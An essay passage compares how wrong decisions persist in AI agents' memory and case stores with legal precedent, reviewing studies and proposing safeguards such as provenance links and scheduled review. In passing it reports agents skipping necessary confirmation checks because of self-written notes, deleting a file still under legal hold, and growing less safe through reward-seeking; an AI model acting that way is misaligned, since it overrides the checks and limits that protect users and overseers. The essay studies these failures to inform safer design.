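Many agents store general rules as well as records of past tasks. Suppose an agent doing chores in a simulated kitchen wrongly concludes that it should search every cupboard to find the microwave. It stores this rule, follows it on later tasks and stores a record of each task. Someone then deletes the rule. The records still show the agent searching the cupboards, so the agent may write the same rule again the next time it draws lessons from them.

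Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term error reproduction for cases in which an agent derives an old rule's error afresh from behaviour that the rule had influenced. In error propagation, by contrast, the agent retrieves and reuses an existing error. Deleting the original rule is not enough to prevent error reproduction, because the task records and any rules already drawn from them remain.

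Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of tasks and whether the agent succeeded at them, but no general rules. For each new task, the agent either uses similar records directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. It chooses between these options based on what has worked before. The researchers tested this with three openly available models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it had not trained on.

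| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Task records only | 53.5% |
| General rules only | 49.0% |
| Task records and general rules | 49.3% |

More directly, Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored their guidance with agents that wrote it in the same way but discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household chores was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was only 3.3 points. The comparison does not show why storing guidance hurt performance. The stored rules might have been too general for later tasks without ever reproducing themselves.

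The evidence that harmful rules give rise to other harmful rules is only correlational. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But the researchers did not report how many rules were in each group, and task difficulty could explain the pattern. A rule used mainly on hard tasks will look harmful, and so may any new rule drawn from those tasks.

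In a small controlled test, wrong rules did less harm than the theory might suggest. An agent attempting 30 tasks succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It therefore succeeded on about one fewer task with the wrong rules than with none. The researchers did not test whether the wrong rules led to new wrong rules.

Screening rules before storing them had mixed results. When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, screened each new rule, an agent that kept only rules raised its success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Anti-Persistence also doesn't fully prevent errors from being reproduced, because bad temporary guidance can affect a task record that the agent later learns from.

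### One wrong moderation decision

Past decisions can help a moderation system agree with human moderators. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), giving one model past decisions raised its exact matches with the recorded decisions by about 12 points, counting matches with wrong decisions as well as right ones. An invented example shows how one wrong decision could spread.

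Suppose a forum bans threats. A member tells a friend, "I'm going to murder you at chess on Sunday," and a hurried moderator removes the comment. The forum's AI system stores the comment and its removal. Similar jokes then arrive one at a time, and for each one the system looks up the most recent similar comment. If the system removes 60% of jokes when the earlier comment was removed and 10% when it was kept, the moderator's mistake raises the next joke's chance of removal from 10% to 60%.

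The system also stores its own decision, which it looks up for the following joke. If the chance that it removed one joke is p, the chance for the next is

0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

After the moderator's mistake, the chances that successive jokes are wrongly removed are 60%, 40%, 30% and 25%. If the moderator had kept the first joke, they would have been 10%, 15%, 17.5% and about 19%. Both series approach 20%, which reflects the system's own errors. The gap between them halves with each joke, so the mistake's effect fades, and on average it causes 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 extra wrongful removal in total.

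If a system copies more closely, with the two percentages at 96% and 1%, the chance of removal still approaches 20%, but the gap shrinks by only 5% with each joke. The system removes about 14 of the next 20 jokes, compared with about two if the moderator had kept the first one.

Even if the moderator corrected the original entry, the system would keep making the same mistake, because it looks up its own more recent decisions. The forum would have to find and correct those too. If the system had also written itself a rule to remove any comment about killing another member, the forum would have to delete that rule, and the system could derive it again from any removals left in the store.

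Retraining makes the mistake even harder to undo. If the forum trains a new model on the 21 stored decisions, about 15 of which are removals, the model may learn to remove roughly 70% of such jokes without consulting the store. Correcting the stored decisions afterwards would not fix the model until someone retrained it.

Yao and colleagues measured effects of about 30 to 55 points, which are closer to the weaker copying in this example, so a single mistake might well fade by itself. It would not fade if the system kept retrieving the original comment because its wording was the closest match. Even the weaker system would then keep removing 60% of the jokes.

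### Has anyone shown lasting moral lock-in?

None of the three main studies shows a deployed AI system becoming locked into a moral mistake. They used written refund requests, tasks with known answers and simulated chores. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers would need to find a wrong moral judgment in a deployed system, correct it at its source, and show that the system kept repeating it. Several other studies come closer in some respect, but none does this.

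*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that memory can carry bad behaviour into later sessions. During minor coding chores, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in 35% to 81% of attempts with such notes, compared with less than 1% without them. The user's instruction had been reasonable for the chores, but 93% of the 599 notes the researchers assessed were broader than the instruction behind them. A check for wrong past decisions would have found nothing to correct. The researchers did not test whether the effect persisted after someone corrected the notes.

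A correct decision can also mislead a model within a single session. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that rightly deleted a file after its legal hold had ended, then deleted another file that was still on hold. In the worst affected of 13 models, one correct action of this kind cut the share of sessions without a violation from 94.5% to 47.1%, though in some models the drop was tiny. Stating each item's current status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested this way, and extra training almost eliminated the violations.

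*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. In a simulated service job, safety sometimes dropped abruptly after particular incidents. The experiments concerned safety rules and reward-seeking more than settled moral judgments.

The study closest to moral judgment is *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), which asked models to choose on behalf of a character, for example how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Describing the character's unrelated good or bad deeds changed the models' choices, although the decision they faced was the same. Each choice came from a single prompt, so the study did not examine whether models would store a bad decision and repeat it.

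## Where the comparison between courts and AI systems holds

None of the experiments followed a wrong moral judgment through years of use, so court cases are still better evidence of how such mistakes last. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on whether AI systems share the features of courts that kept *Plessy* and *Korematsu* in place.

### Who can reopen a case

The Supreme Court needed a suitable case before it could overrule *Korematsu*, and none came for decades. An AI developer's staff can open any stored case without waiting for a lawsuit, change the outcome and test the result the same afternoon, which makes lock-in less likely in AI.

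But a litigant can force a court to answer. Four women in Montgomery obtained a ruling on segregated buses although the officials they sued did not want one. When an AI system refuses a customer a refund, the customer usually can't make anyone reconsider the past case behind the refusal, and may not know there was one. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on using law to guide AI systems in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They point out that citizens of a democracy can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, while few methods of guiding AI give the public a meaningful role. A developer's freedom to reopen cases therefore helps only with mistakes the developer notices and wants to fix.

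Obedient AI systems could also make test cases rarer. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to comply with the law as a minimum, but concede that systems which never resisted a law or contested a settled reading of it would also cause problems. If a perfectly obedient system had controlled the coach doors in Louisiana in 1892, Homer Plessy could not have sat in the white coach, and he would have had no arrest to challenge.

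### Reasons and dissents

The Ninth Circuit could judge in 1987 how much the hidden army report mattered because the justices had written down their reasoning in 1943. A case store may contain only facts and outcomes, which makes mistakes more likely to become locked in. A reviewer could see that a forum removed a joke about murdering a friend at chess, but not whether the moderator misread the joke or knew something worrying about the member.

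A model can easily write a reason for every decision, but Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable and fail to capture what produced it. Judges can hide their real reasons too, but other judges on the panel can contradict them in print.

Minority views are also easier to lose in AI systems than in courts. Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* was still in the law reports when the Court decided *Brown* 58 years later. Caputo calls large general-purpose models "majoritarian machines" because the predominant view in their training data tends to predominate in their output unless developers train them otherwise. He adds that asking the public does not necessarily solve this. When Anthropic drew up principles for a model with members of the public, it included those that a majority of voters supported and left out minority views.

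### What a correction leaves behind

Overruling a precedent does not undo everything built on it, as prisoners convicted under the old British rule on accomplices found after *Jogee*. Corrections to AI systems can be similarly incomplete, depending on where the mistake is.

| Where the wrong decision is | How a developer can remove it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that the model receives with each request | Edit the text | Stored decisions made under the old text |
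| A store of past cases | Correct or delete the entry | Later decisions and rules that drew on it |
| The model's parameters | Train the model again | The same behaviour, if the new training data include the old model's decisions |

Kolt and colleagues note that changes to training can cost much more than changes to instructions or filters. Training also makes a case's effects harder to trace. Lawyers can search for every later ruling that cites an overruled precedent, but a model's parameters contain no citations. Lock-in is therefore more likely than in courts once a developer has trained a model on a mistaken case. It is less likely if the system only looks the case up and someone also checks the decisions that relied on it.

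### Disagreement between judges

When courts disagree, litigants and higher courts have a reason to look at the question again. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A developer may therefore see no disagreement to investigate, which makes the mistakes more likely to become entrenched.

Having several copies of an AI system vote doesn't correct an error they share, just as adding judges with the same bias would not have corrected the segregation rulings. If each copy misreads a refund policy and refuses a certain kind of valid claim 90% of the time, a majority of three copies will refuse it about 97% of the time.

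Different models are more useful as a check. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 the 34 fictional requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, each gave the same answer twice on 32 of them. This shows that one model can answer consistently where another does not, though it does not show that the consistent answers were right. A developer could send cases to human reviewers when two different models disagree.

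### Reliance on a behaviour

People can come to depend on an AI system's mistake much as they depend on a wrong precedent. Suppose an online shop's system approves refunds up to twenty days late because of one wrongly decided past case. Customers plan around the longer deadline, and another company starts selling a service that files late claims for them. Correcting the case would upset the customers and might put the claims service out of business.

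Reliance therefore makes lock-in more likely in both law and AI, but a developer may weigh that reliance less fairly than a court would. If the system's mistake was to refuse valid claims, the shop that pays the developer would gain from it, while the people refused may have no dealings with the developer. In *Brown*, the justices heard from both the states that had relied on *Plessy* and the families it harmed.

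### Is AI guidance more like legislation?

A critic could object that courts are the wrong comparison. Judges decide disputes that others bring to them, and they have to explain how each ruling fits with earlier ones. A developer writes its guidance in advance, invents many of the examples and can replace the whole document. That is closer to passing legislation or editing a handbook. A legislature can repeal a law without showing that it was wrong when passed, so stare decisis would be irrelevant. Calling a stored example a precedent might even do harm by making staff reluctant to delete a bad one.

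The objection is largely right about published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Kolt and colleagues favour borrowing from law, but they write that how developers produce these documents "differs markedly" from how law is made. Companies write most of them with little public input, so "editing" describes the process better than "legislation".

It is less convincing for a system like the one Chen and Zhang built, where people have already decided real disputes and the model must follow the decisions it accepts as relevant. It is weakest for an agent that stores its own decisions, because nobody drafts or edits them before the agent reuses them.

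In both of these systems, the model resembles a lower court, and the developer resembles a legislature that can correct it. Caputo draws a similar comparison with Congress, which can pass a statute that reverses a court's decision and gives courts a new point to reason from. Congress could not do this to *Plessy* or *Korematsu* because both rested on the Constitution. The history of courts is therefore a better guide to how a mistake spreads through later decisions than to how hard it is for a developer to remove one.

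### The danger of easy revision

Guidance that is easy to correct is also easy to make worse. When mobs and state officials resisted desegregation in Little Rock, the Supreme Court refused to postpone it. A company under similar pressure from a government or a large customer could change a few stored outcomes overnight, and its users might never find out. Kolt and colleagues warn that organisations that control AI systems could exercise arbitrary power over users and everyone else the systems' decisions affect.

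They argue that designing AI systems to obey the law would limit this power, much as company officers must obey the law whatever their employer wants. But the limit can only be as good as the law, which in 1900 required segregated railway coaches in Louisiana. They acknowledge that strict compliance can be unjust and list what AI systems should do about oppressive laws among the field's open questions.

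Frequent changes also give people with identical claims different answers depending on the week they apply. Equal treatment is a good reason to avoid changes that correct nothing, though a poor reason to repeat a mistake. Models are already somewhat inconsistent without such changes. When Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek repeat decisions on close calls, with the same correct past cases available, about 15% of its answers changed.

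Developers also can't avoid the problem by discarding past cases, because correct ones may help. In a small test of 24 questions that each took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a deadline, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time by itself and 93.8% of the time when given three correctly decided cases.

### Safeguards for a case store

Good safeguards would make mistakes easier to find without making every decision easier to change. The comparison with courts supports five such safeguards, and researchers have proposed or tried at least part of each.

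People who decide a case could record their reasons and any disagreement along with the outcome. Caputo proposes that members of the public discuss how AI systems should act in particular cases, and that developers feed the participants' decisions, reasons and points of disagreement back into the system. He says experiments are needed to find out which of his proposals work. Feng and colleagues want to collect ratings, which would show disagreement as a spread of scores, and they point to an existing method that also captures how uncertain each person is. They suggest that a case makes a weak precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view about it. A forum could apply this by giving less weight to a removal that split its moderators than to a unanimous one.

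Each stored decision could also list the earlier cases it relied on. In the chess example, the forum could then follow the links from the moderator's mistake to the jokes that its AI system removed afterwards. Leake and Whitehead (2007), in *Case Provenance*, observed that case-based systems routinely recorded their results but not how they had derived each new case. They tested such links on two sets of data and found them useful for passing corrections to other cases and for deciding which cases to check. The links should trigger a review rather than automatic deletion, because some of the later decisions may be right for other reasons. They also can't correct a model that has already been trained, although a developer could record which cases it used in each round of training to know when to retrain.

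A reviewer who decides an old case afresh, without seeing its outcome, cannot simply defer to that outcome as Chief Justice Taft deferred to earlier courts in *Gong Lum*. Yao and colleagues tested such a check. To save effort, one version decided all the retrieved cases together, then rechecked only the uncertain ones and those that most closely matched the request. The method seemed to remove most of the influence of wrong outcomes, but it missed its planned target and may do some harm when the stored outcomes are correct. With an error-free store, re-deciding the cases changed between 22% and 30% of DeepSeek's answers, compared with 15% on simple repetition. The increase was clear for only one of the four versions. The researchers therefore recommend testing such checks on correct records as well as faulty ones.

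Even a fresh decision relies on the facts stored with the original case. A judge who re-decided *Korematsu* in 1950 from the same record would still have read General DeWitt's altered report. Reviewers need a way to question the facts of a case as well as its outcome.

Scheduled review would help with mistakes that nobody complains about. Case-based computing has long used it. Zhang, Zhang and Leake, in *Case-Base Maintenance*, describe the traditional method, which is to pause the system periodically and examine the entire store when deciding what to delete. They propose a continuous method for systems that receive too much data to pause. But this research mostly aimed to keep systems efficient and accurate. Wilson and Leake (2001), in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners*, list its concerns as keeping a store consistent, preserving its competence and controlling its growth. A store in which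 every case repeats the same moral mistake would pass a check for consistency. Wilson and Leake also recognise that a system's other knowledge can need as much maintenance as its cases, and this would include any rules an agent has written for itself.

Finally, somebody needs clear authority to overrule a stored case. Caputo wants "meta-level oversight" of how models reason from one case to the next, ideally through public deliberation. Kolt and colleagues, including Caputo, propose independent testing before and after release, official certification for high-risk uses, and outside access to the instructions developers actually give their models. These measures would mostly let outsiders examine a system's guidance in general. Correcting a particular case requires a body more like an appeal court, which could hear from the people affected, change the recorded outcome and publish its reasons.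 Having to publish reasons would also make it harder for a developer to give in to pressure quietly.

Unlike a court, this body should be able to act without waiting for a complaint. Its members should not all come from the group that made the original decisions, or share that group's assumptions. The Supreme Court always had the power to overrule *Plessy*, but for decades most of its justices saw nothing wrong with it.
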